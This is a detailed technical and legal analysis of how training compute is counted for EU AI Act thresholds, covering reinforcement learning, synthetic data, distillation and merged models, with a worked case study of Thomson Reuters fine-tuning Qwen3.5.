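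An H100 can read about 3.4 trillion bytes per second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights. When it generates one rollout at a time, it performs two FLOP with each weight, which comes to 3.4 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Generating many rollouts together raises this, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Reaching the peak would take about 300 rollouts at a time. In a model like V3, each routed expert receives only one token in 32 on average, so reaching the peak in the experts would take more than 9,000.

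Rollouts also differ in length, so chips that finish early may have to wait for the longest one. To shorten the wait, DeepSeek used V3's extra prediction module to draft upcoming tokens, which the main model then checked. This saves time but adds some arithmetic, because the main model also processes the drafts it rejects. Between the generating, scoring and updating steps, DeepSeek's software moved models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next step.

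Estimating R1-Zero's compute from its chip hours alone, with an assumed utilisation of 50%, gives 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the operation count with 8,000-token rollouts. A provider can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, but must measure it separately for generation and for updates.

An estimate based on chip time also has to include all the machines. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes five small runs of 8 to 18 chip hours, in which one or two chips trained a model and another ran a frozen model that scored its output. Counting only the training chips would have left out a third to a half of the hardware. The total also depends on whether it covers only the measured steps or all the time the chips were reserved. In one run, the measured steps took 715 chip-seconds each, but the researchers had the chips reserved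 for 809 per step, 13% more. In the other four, the difference was 1% to 8%.

In large runs, rollouts may come from older chips, another data centre or servers that also handle customer requests. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips for updates at 35% utilisation and 3,000 chips of the same type for generation at 5%. Together they do as much useful arithmetic as 500 chips at full speed. Applying 35% to all 4,000 chips gives 1,400, almost three times the true figure. Leaving out the generation chips gives 350. The true figure is 43% higher than that, which is outside the Commission's margin.

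### Larger runs

R1's reinforcement learning used little compute by later standards. In its 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that compute for training models to reason was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning could reach a large share of a developer's compute at that rate, but once it takes up most of it, it can grow only as fast as the total.

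Shen and colleagues' chess experiments offer some evidence that spending a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning can be worthwhile. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. Counting only the 6N for updates, instead of 10N, would have lowered the 32% to 22%.

With a share of that size, the choice of coefficient can decide a model's legal class. For example, the base model of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) took 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reinforcement learning and other later training would have to add 2.3 × 10²⁴ to reach the systemic-risk threshold. At 10N per token, with 34.7 billion active parameters and no allowance for attention, the model would have to generate about 6.6 trillion tokens, some 30 times as many as R1-Zero could have generated with every rollout at its maximum length. If the provider used 6ND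 for the same tokens, it would report a total of 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the 30% margin but below the threshold, so the model would be wrongly classified.

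## Synthetic data, distillation and merged models: whose compute counts

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data, so that work naturally counts as part of its training. It is less clear whether to count the work when a different model generated the data, perhaps months earlier and at another company. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Developers also build new models from the weights of old ones. The operations in all these cases are easy to count, but people disagree about which ones belong in the total. For one 8-billion-parameter student, the total ranges from 4.8 × 10²² to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on which operations are included.

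### Four sets of rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, gives the shortest set of rules in its 2024 brief *Measuring Training Compute*. The Forum leaves out compute used on discarded versions of a model because their information does not go into the final one. If a developer joins several independently trained models and trains the result further, the Forum treats the result as one model and counts all the compute. The brief doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

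Erben and colleagues count only computation that updates the final model or creates inputs that depend on its current state, which leaves out most synthetic text from another model. They liken such text to text written by people, since a developer can store either kind, reuse it and pass it on to train quite different models. They also argue that synthetic text is hard to account for in practice, because an auditor can hardly tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, let alone which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, for example, is a collection of rated answers from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. They concede, however, that recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

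The European Commission starts from that recital. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the broadest count. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including the training of teacher models and of versions it later discards, because developers could move compute into any activity that was exempt. They make two main exceptions. The first is for open models and datasets that the developer gets free from others, because anyone can use them and the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. The second is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage it.

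| Compute used for | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission (cumulative total) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not mentioned | No | No | Only if the developer made it |
| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | No | No | Yes, unless it is someone else's open model |
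| Failed experiments | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training weights that the model reuses | Yes, if trained further together | Yes, with an exception for experts | Yes | Yes, unless they come from someone else's open model |

### The Commission's two definitions

The Commission's narrow count, for the 10²³ threshold, covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The cumulative total, for the 10²⁵ threshold, includes

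- everything in the narrow count
- the forward passes that generate synthetic data, if the data is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards
- the training of any existing weights that the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

Providers need not include

- generating publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
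- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- research and failed experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them
- training the parent models used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value networks
- recomputation to save memory.

In the European Commission's example of the rule on discarded samples, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the provider needed them to find the 10. The rule is hard to separate from the exemption for failed experiments, which expressly covers failed experiments in generating synthetic data. If a provider generates ten batches of data, tests them and trains on the best one, it could call the other nine rejected samples, which count, or failed experiments, which don't. The choice changes the counted generation compute by a factor of ten. The Commission's reasoning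 favours counting them, since the provider found the best batch by comparing all ten.

The exemption for teachers also fits poorly with the general rule, because a teacher's training contributes to what the student can do. The Commission gives no reason. One possible reason is that a provider often can't find out how much compute went into training someone else's teacher. Another is that one teacher can have dozens of students, and its training would count in full for each of them. The exemption covers only the teacher's training, so running the teacher to produce private data still counts.

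### One student under each set of rules

Suppose that a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens. The developer keeps the best tenth and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on it once. Suppose also that the teacher learned from 15 trillion tokens. Without attention, the compute is

- Training the teacher: 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Generating the data: 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
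- Training the student: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

| Rules | What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Student's training | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Erben and colleagues | Student's training | 4.8 × 10²² |
| European Commission, parameter updates only | Student's training | 4.8 × 10²² |
| European Commission, cumulative, private data | Generation and student's training | 8.05 × 10²⁴ |
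| European Commission, cumulative, public data | Student's training | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Casper and colleagues, someone else's open teacher | Generation and student's training | 8.05 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues, developer's own teacher | All three | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

The Forum's row is an inference, since the brief does not address this. The figure in the last row would be even higher if the developer had run failed experiments.

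Under the Commission's two definitions, the student's narrow count is below the threshold for a general-purpose model, but its cumulative total is 80% of the threshold for systemic risk. With the 30% margin, the true total could be above the systemic-risk threshold. Only general-purpose models can fall into the systemic-risk class, so a provider could argue that the cumulative total doesn't matter for this student. That argument would be risky, because 10²³ FLOP is only an indicative criterion for general-purpose models, and a student of such a large teacher may well be versatile enough to qualify as one anyway.

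Most models learn from a mixture of synthetic and other data, but generating the synthetic part can still take most of the compute. If the student also trained on 14 trillion tokens written by people, its own training would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the synthetic 7% of its data would take 11 times as much.

For a student that learns only from synthetic data, the ratio of generation to training is

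T ÷ (3 × S × k × e)

where T and S are the active parameters of the teacher and the student, k is the share of tokens the developer keeps and e is the number of times the student goes through them. In the example this is 400 ÷ (3 × 8 × 0.1 × 1), or 167. Even if the teacher is no larger than the student and the developer keeps everything, generation adds a third to the compute of a single pass, slightly more than the Commission's margin allows a provider to miss.

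### Numbers the provider may not have

The total depends heavily on k, which a provider who buys the data may not know. Erben and colleagues give the examples of keeping the best of 10 answers or the best of 100. Producing the same trillion tokens with a teacher that has 400 billion active parameters takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP if the seller kept everything, 8 × 10²⁴ if it kept a tenth and 8 × 10²⁵ if it kept a hundredth. The student would cross the systemic-risk threshold once the seller generated about 12.4 tokens for each one kept.

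An earlier draft of the guidelines, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have let providers use reasonable estimates for data from third parties, as long as they documented the method. The final version omits this. A buyer who doesn't know the rejection rate can hardly claim to be within the 30% margin, so it would be wise to ask the seller for the number of tokens generated as well as the number delivered. When a developer queries a closed model, Casper and colleagues suggest using the market price of compute to make the estimate.

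Choosing the best samples also takes compute. If a second model with 400 billion active parameters reads all 10 trillion tokens to grade them, that adds 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the cumulative total to 1.6 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. An 8-billion-parameter grader would add only 2%. The Commission's rule on synthetic data covers the passes that generate the data and doesn't mention grading, but the general rule seems to include grading because it makes the data good.

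### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Besides finished text, a teacher can provide soft labels, which are its probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a text. The student can learn to match these probabilities. If the teacher processes a trillion tokens of existing text to produce them, this takes 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Including the student's training, the total is 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

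Erben and colleagues would count the compute a teacher model uses to produce soft labels, but not the compute it uses to generate text, because they say soft labels depend on the state of the student. That is true when the student writes the text and the teacher assesses it. But if the text is fixed, the teacher gives the same probabilities whatever the student has learned, and a developer can store them for other students with the same vocabulary. Such labels should therefore be exempt under the study's own test, which is whether the data can be reused.

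The Commission doesn't discuss soft labels separately. The student's loss is computed from them, so a regulator might argue that producing them contributes directly to parameter updates. The student's training compute would then be well above 10²³ FLOP, whereas a student trained on a trillion tokens of the teacher's text would fall below it.

### When the provider also made the teacher

The European Commission treats all development that a provider carries out after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a small model that a provider distils from its own large one does not count as a new model with its own, much lower total. The Commission mentions distillation, merging and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) as techniques that make models hard to tell apart. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose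 AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant therefore remains a general-purpose model if the larger one was.

That seems right for a quantised copy, which has no pre-training run of its own. It is harder to reconcile with the exemption for parent models when the provider trains the student from scratch. The guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities, and a student trained from random weights on a trillion tokens seems to have had one. If the student instead starts from part of the teacher's weights, the provider must include the compute used to train those weights. One of the first things to establish is therefore whether the student inherited any weights.

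### Tülu 3 405B

Erben and colleagues work through the preference tuning of Tülu 3 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI built on Llama 3.1 405B. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. AllenAI used a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

- The model, already fine-tuned on example answers, and a pool of other models answered a set of prompts.
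- Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, graded the answers, and AllenAI formed pairs of useful and less useful ones.
- A frozen reference model, as in GRPO, computed how probable it found each answer.
- Training made the model favour the better answer of each pair more strongly than the reference model did.

The prompts, answers, grades and pairs could all serve to train another model, so the study leaves out the compute behind them. The reference model's probabilities are useful only for this model, so it includes them. Each token then takes 6N for training and 2N for the reference model. With about 150 million tokens, that is

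8 × 1.5 × 10⁸ × 4.05 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 1/80,000 of the roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original model, and it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The boundary makes no practical difference in this case. Suppose that a model with 405 billion parameters generated every answer, that AllenAI generated ten tokens for each one it kept, and that an equally large grader read them all. If the data were private, the Commission's cumulative total would then include another 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than 0.01% of the original training compute.

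Erben and colleagues worry that methods using so little compute can strengthen particular abilities that matter for systemic risk. They would let regulators require providers to count a technique even if it falls below the study's 20% limit for detailed tracking. A regulator might learn from this that the provider had used the technique, but would learn more by testing the model, since adding 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁵ would not change any model's class.

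### Merging weights

Merging combines several models of the same architecture into one, usually by averaging each weight. The simplest kind averages several saved versions from a single training run and adds almost no compute. If the models were trained on different data, Erben and colleagues count the training compute of any shared base model once, then add the additional compute used to train each specialised model.

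Counting the base model more than once can put a merged model in the wrong class. Suppose a base model took 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, like MAI-Base-1, and a developer trains three specialists from it with 5 × 10²³ FLOP each and merges them.

- Base once, plus each specialist's extra training: 7.7 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 5 × 10²³ = 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Sum of the three models' full totals: 3 × 8.2 × 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

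The first figure is just below the systemic-risk threshold and the second is well above it. The first is right because the base model was trained only once. The European Commission requires providers to include the compute used to train the combined weights. This is compatible with the first figure, though an example in the guidelines would help.

If the developer trained a fourth specialist and left it out of the merge, its compute would count only under the rules of Casper and colleagues, unless the Commission treated it like a discarded sample. The two cases are similar because training several models and releasing the best one also uses compute to find something better, and people learn little from it beyond which model was best.

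### Ten models in one mixture of experts

DeepSeek trained the experts in DeepSeek-V3 together from the start. A developer can also train several models separately and then combine them as the experts of a new model, by adding a router and usually doing some joint training. Erben and colleagues ask how to count the training compute of a model built this way from ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

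They count only the largest of the ten models, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP plus any joint training. They argue that the new model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had, much like an ensemble, in which separate models answer together with their weights unchanged. The Commission's rule on reused weights suggests using the sum, 10²⁶ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would reach the same figure if the developer trained the combined model further, and so would Casper and colleagues unless some of the ten were other people's open models.

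The AI Office draft named mixture-of-experts models as a case where the compute of the original models should be added up. The final guidelines don't mention the technique in this rule. The omission may only be meant to avoid confusion with models like DeepSeek-V3, which use mixture-of-experts but have no original models whose compute could be added. If a developer turns ten finished models into experts, those are still pre-existing weights, so the rule would still seem to apply.

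Counting only the largest of the separately trained models lets developers underreport compute, as the study acknowledges. A company could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, use another 5 × 10²³ for joint training and report 9.5 × 10²⁴, although it had used more than nine times the threshold of 10²⁵. The study accepts this risk for now on the grounds that there is no evidence that developers do this or that it would save them compute. But its guidance is inconsistent, because it adds up the compute of separately trained components when a model handles both text and images. Two models of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore count as 2 × 10²⁵ if one handled images and the other text, but as 10²⁵ if both were experts in text.

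As with merged models, compute that the models share should be counted only once. Suppose all ten models came from one base that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each took another 10²⁴ FLOP of its own. The largest total is still 10²⁵ FLOP and the ten totals still add up to 10²⁶, but the chips performed only 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The figure to report is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP plus the compute for any joint training.

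### Where the rules would move compute

The Commission's exemption gives a provider with a large private dataset an incentive to publish it, because doing so can lower the provider's cumulative total. In the example of the 8-billion-parameter student, publishing would remove more than 99% of the total without changing the model. Competitors would also get the data, which may be enough to deter publication. Casper and colleagues propose letting regulators count anything the developer itself released within a set period before development began, for example six months.

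Because rejected samples count, a provider near the threshold could lower its total by filtering less strictly, but it would get a worse model. It could also pay people to write the data, which uses no countable compute. Casper and colleagues therefore want a separate spending threshold, so that a company can't avoid both thresholds by switching between expensive human data and compute-intensive machine data. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in cost thresholds, because nobody has settled whether to include expenses such as salaries and because computation gets cheaper every year.

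Erben and colleagues would count the compute used for safety work, because the same training often makes a model both safer and more capable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem but would allow exemptions, each with an auditable justification. Training a model to refuse requests usually takes too little compute to change the model's class.

Casper and colleagues' main example of a misleading account is weaker than it looks. They object that the direct costs DeepSeek reported for V3, less than $6 million, leave out R1, which V3 learned from during its later training. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, so V3's total already included most of the teacher's compute. If the teacher was like the R1 that DeepSeek released, the part left out was equal to about 5% of V3's chip hours. DeepSeek had not published R1's chip hours when Casper and colleagues wrote, and their general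 point still holds for a student whose teacher had a separate and much larger training run.

### Whether the total still predicts capability

Laws use compute because it predicts what a model can do, so a good rule should preserve that relationship. The evidence for the relationship comes mainly from training runs. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which models from larger runs predicted text better. A total made up almost entirely of generated and rejected tokens is a different quantity, and nobody has shown that it predicts capability equally well.

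In the example, neither total seems a good guide to the model's capability. The cumulative total, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds the 6ND estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens would probably be much less capable. The narrow total, 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, leaves out the teacher, whose data can make a large difference. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which training on synthetic problems raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, with only about 2% more training compute. The gain was in one narrow skill, and they add that small models seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones.

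Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose correcting for capability instead of deciding whose operations to include. When a model learns from an existing one, they suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to about ten times. The student's 4.8 × 10²² FLOP would then count as up to 4.8 × 10²³, above the EU's lower threshold and far below the upper one. That may reflect its ability better than either of the other figures. When a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training, they suggest allowing for a saving of 20% to 76%. If this means estimating the compute needed to train the same model from scratch, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the systemic-risk threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

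No count will match capability in every case, so it matters how easily someone can correct a mistake. A provider whose total is misleadingly high can notify the Commission and argue, with test results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider. Its duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument, which gives it a strong reason to act quickly. If the total is misleadingly low, the Commission can still place the model in the systemic-risk class, but it must first notice the model, and the provider has no reason to help. This favours the wider count for the EU's purposes, even though it will sometimes catch a small model that learned from a great deal of discarded text.

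## Thomson: modifying a model whose training history is not known

A company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train it. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters presented Thomson-1.0-Large, a language model for legal, tax and news work. It made the model by further training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights Alibaba had released that February. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. Thomson Reuters has published an estimate of its own compute, but Alibaba has published none for Qwen3.5.

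### The estimate by stage

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages of training, starting with a short re-alignment that changed how the model handles politically contested topics. The team then continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens, split roughly equally between proprietary documents, synthetic rewritings of those documents, and general text to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. They averaged the resulting weights with the earlier ones, which restored abilities that this stage had damaged. Finally, they ran two rounds of DPO (the preference tuning that AllenAI used for Tülu 3) and two rounds of reinforcement learning.

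The compute estimate uses the Commission's hardware-based formula, with a peak 16-bit speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Nvidia's B200 chip. During reinforcement learning, 32 additional chips ran language models that judged the answers.

| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10²³ |
| DPO, both rounds | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
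| Reinforcement learning, round 1 | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.76 × 10²² |
| Judges, round 1 | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, round 2 | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10²³ |
| Judges, round 2 | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10²³ |

The run took 87,842 chip hours and cost less than $450,000, or roughly $5 per chip hour. The re-alignment, which the team lists separately, added only 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

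Chen and colleagues also offer an architecture-based estimate as an independent cross-check. They give the formula, 6ND with active parameters, but put no numbers into it. For continued pre-training the numbers are available, since Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters:

6 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ × 2.0 × 10¹¹ = 2.04 × 10²² FLOP

The hardware-based figure for the same stage is 12 times as high. Attention explains almost none of the gap. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists full attention in only 15 of Qwen3.5's 60 layers and Gated DeltaNet in the rest. At the 8,192-token sequences used in this stage, the two mechanisms together add about 7% to 6ND. The model would have had to process almost 2.5 trillion tokens to need 2.50 × 10²³ FLOP.

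### Busy time and MFU

The most likely explanation is that the 85% is "GPU utilisation" rather than MFU. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports this figure, which is the share of time the chips were busy. A chip counts as busy even if most of its processing units are idle, or if the program is waiting for data from memory or passing data to another chip.

Both figures can be correct for the same run. Each of Thomson Reuters's chips processed about 1,500 tokens per second in continued pre-training. At 102 billion FLOP per token, that is 156 trillion FLOP/s, or 7% of the B200's peak. A chip has an MFU of 7% if it is busy 85% of the time and does useful arithmetic at 8% of its peak while busy.

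Chen and colleagues took the percentages from the training of a smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small, but don't say which measure they used. The 85% can't be MFU for that model either. Thomson-1.0-Small started from Qwen3.6-35B, and its continued pre-training used 128 chips for 94 hours. The chips could have performed at most 9.8 × 10²² FLOP in that time. If the small model also processed 200 billion tokens, 6ND gives 4.2 × 10²² FLOP even with all 35 billion parameters counted as active. That would be 43% of the maximum, and the true share must be much lower because this is also a mixture-of-experts model.

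An MFU of 7% is poor but believable. Thomson Reuters's software divided the large model's layers among eight groups of chips and each text among 16 chips. If it processed one text at a time, each expert received an average of 160 tokens, fewer than the nearly 300 a B200 needs to keep multiplying without waiting for data from memory.

A developer can distinguish busy time from MFU by dividing the operation count by the chips' peak, as in the calculation above. Nvidia's more detailed monitoring also shows the share of time a chip's matrix-multiplication units were active. This share is closer to MFU, though it still includes recomputation and padding.

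The correction lowers the estimate for continued pre-training to about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of tokens for the later stages, so the compute for those stages can only be estimated as a range. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP in those stages.

- If the reported percentages are too high by the same factor of 12 throughout, the whole run took 3.8 × 10²² FLOP.
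- If the later stages had an average MFU of 20%, it took 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.
- If they had run at the full 16-bit peak, it would have taken 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still less than the reported total.

The lowest of the three estimates is probably the best guess, and it may still be too high. In the first round of reinforcement learning, 80 of the 208 chips seem to have been generating answers, which takes up a chip's time but involves very little arithmetic. For the reported total to be within the Commission's 30% margin, the later stages would have needed an MFU of at least 72%.

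### The one-third rule

Section 3.2 of the guidelines covers downstream modifiers, companies that change a model first trained by someone else. The European Commission considers a modifier a new provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the amount of compute used for the modification as an indicative criterion for this.

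| What the modifier can find out | Limit for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute, or enough to estimate it | A third of that compute |
| Neither, and the original has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Neither, and the original does not have systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The Commission made the limit relative because the same additional data costs more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would favour companies that modify small models. This also makes the rule easier to apply than it looks. If the modifier trains all the weights in the ordinary way, the number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out:

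6 × N × D(modification) > ⅓ × 6 × N × D(original)

D(modification) > ⅓ × D(original)

The modifier then only has to compare token counts. It needs the number of parameters only if it uses one of the fallback limits. For reinforcement learning or adapters, it has to adjust the factor of 6 on the left-hand side.

The two classes normally begin at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so each fallback is roughly the lowest value that a third of the original's compute can have in that class. Not knowing the original's compute therefore rarely raises a modifier's limit and can lower it a lot. The exceptions are models that belong to a class despite having less compute than its threshold. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the real limit is 3 × 10²⁴, but a modifier who can't estimate the original's compute has a limit 90 times lower.

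If the original model has no systemic risk, the Commission uses its narrow count, which includes only parameter updates. Thomson Reuters could argue that this count excludes the judges, which account for 6% of its reported total. The guidelines don't specify whether running such judges counts.

If the original model has no systemic risk, crossing the limit has modest consequences. The new provider must document its modification, publish a summary of the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data, but it does not have to document the original training. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk.

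### How much compute Qwen3.5 took

Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters, so a third of its training compute is 2 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ × D, where D is the number of training tokens. This equals Thomson Reuters's reported 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP if D is about 13.5 trillion. The modification took less than a third of Qwen3.5's training compute only if Qwen3.5 was trained on more tokens than that.

Alibaba Cloud's announcement of Qwen3.5 does not state D. It mentions a "significantly larger scale of visual-text tokens" than for the previous generation, Qwen3, and training software that scales to "tens of trillions of tokens". SemiAnalysis notes that Alibaba has not published a formal technical report. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). The Commission's Models C and E, with 36 trillion tokens each, appear to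 be two small Qwen3 models.

If Qwen3.5 had at least as many tokens as Qwen3, its pre-training took at least

6 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ × 3.6 × 10¹³ = 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and a third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁴. This leaves out attention and reinforcement learning, both of which would raise the limit. The table compares Thomson Reuters's reported total, and the lower estimate of 3.8 × 10²², with the limit under several assumptions.

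| Assumption about Qwen3.5 | Limit (FLOP) | Reported total | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Under | Under |
| 20 trillion tokens | 6.8 × 10²³ | Under | Under |
| 10 trillion tokens | 3.4 × 10²³ | Over | Under |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Over | Slightly over |
| Unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Under | Under |

With 36 trillion tokens, utilisation does not affect the outcome. Even if every B200 had run at its full 16-bit peak for the whole period, the modification would have used 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 19% of the original's compute. Under the fallback for a model without systemic risk, utilisation could change the outcome. The reported total is 14 times the limit, but the lower estimate is only about 14% above it, and would be below it if the MFU of the later stages was under 3%.

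The outcome therefore depends on what counts as being able to estimate the original's compute. Nobody outside Alibaba can estimate Qwen3.5's token count to within 30%. If an estimate has to be that accurate, Thomson Reuters can't make one, and the fallback applies. If a well-supported minimum is enough, the modification is under the limit. The second reading seems better, because applying the rule only requires knowing which of two numbers is larger, and a minimum can show that. It would also be odd to use a limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for a model that almost certainly took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. But section 3.2 does not specify how accurate the estimate must be or how hard a modifier has to look for information.

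This example illustrates the arithmetic and does not establish Thomson Reuters's legal position, which also depends on how the company offers the model in the EU and whether the Commission considers the change significant.

Chen and colleagues test only the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. They conclude that Thomson is below it because the compute they used themselves, 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, is below it. The conclusion is probably right, but they leave out Qwen3.5's training compute, which counts toward the cumulative total because Thomson started from Qwen3.5's weights. If Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the total is about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would exceed the threshold only if Qwen3.5 had been trained on more than 90 trillion tokens.

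The smaller model is closer to the limit of a third of the original model's training compute. If Qwen3.6-35B uses 3 billion parameters per token, like earlier Qwen models of about that size, and was also trained on 36 trillion tokens, the limit would be 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Chen and colleagues report 1.63 × 10²³ for Thomson-1.0-Small, which is three quarters of that limit but would exceed it if the original was trained on fewer than 27 trillion tokens. Counting operations would give 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for continued pre-training, instead of the reported 8.3 × 10²². A developer that mistakes busy time for MFU could therefore overestimate its compute and take on duties that it does not have.

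### Significant changes from little compute

Compute is a rough guide to how much a modification changes a model. On the tests that Chen and colleagues used, the modification raised Qwen3.5's average score from 73.0 to 78.5 and its score on a benchmark of long legal tasks from 70.6 to 85.7, but lowered its coding score from 43.9 to 39.9. If the lower estimate is right, the modification took about 1% of the compute used to train Qwen3.5.

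The re-alignment stage is a more extreme case. It took 210 chip hours and, by the team's estimate, 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one seven-thousandth of Qwen3.5's compute. The resulting model, Snowdon-1.0-Large, scored 85.3 for political neutrality, up from 51.5, but passed only 78.8% of a set of adversarial safety tests, down from 95.9%. Later training raised the pass rate to 93.4% in Thomson. A company that stopped after re-alignment would have released a model with noticeably weaker safeguards, but would have used far too little compute to count as a provider under the compute criterion.

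The criterion is only indicative, so the European Commission could still treat such a change as significant. The Commission says that few modifications may meet the criterion today and calls it primarily forward-looking. More will meet it as companies use more compute on modifications. The criterion makes sense for documentation duties, since a run that uses a third of the original model's compute usually adds a lot of data worth documenting, but it makes less sense for safety because a small amount of training can undo much of a model's safety training.

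Chen and colleagues expect to start later generations from their own earlier models, but Section 3.2 doesn't specify whether the compute of successive rounds is added together. If it is, and Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, three rounds at the reported 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP each would exceed a third of the original model's training compute. At 3.8 × 10²² FLOP per round, it would take more than 30 rounds.

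A similar gap exists near the upper threshold. Suppose that a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another company uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it. The cumulative total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold, but the modification used less than a third of the original model's training compute, so by the indicative criterion the company that modified it is not a provider. The original provider's model is still below the threshold. Section 3.2 does not address this case.

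### Fine-tuning a closed model through a hosted service

Thomson Reuters had the weights, the chips and its own logs, but many firms that customise a model have none of these. They upload examples to a service run by the developer of a closed model, pay by the token and get access to a customised version. They don't know which chips the service uses or how many parameters the model has, and often don't know whether the service trained the whole model or only an adapter.

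A firm that fine-tunes a model through an API, the programming interface of a hosted service, may not count as the modifier. The European Commission says in a footnote that this has to be decided case by case and that who controls the weights may be an important factor, and it gives API fine-tuning as an example. If the developer keeps the weights and runs the training, there is a good argument that the developer made the modification. A cautious firm can still check whether being the modifier would make a difference.

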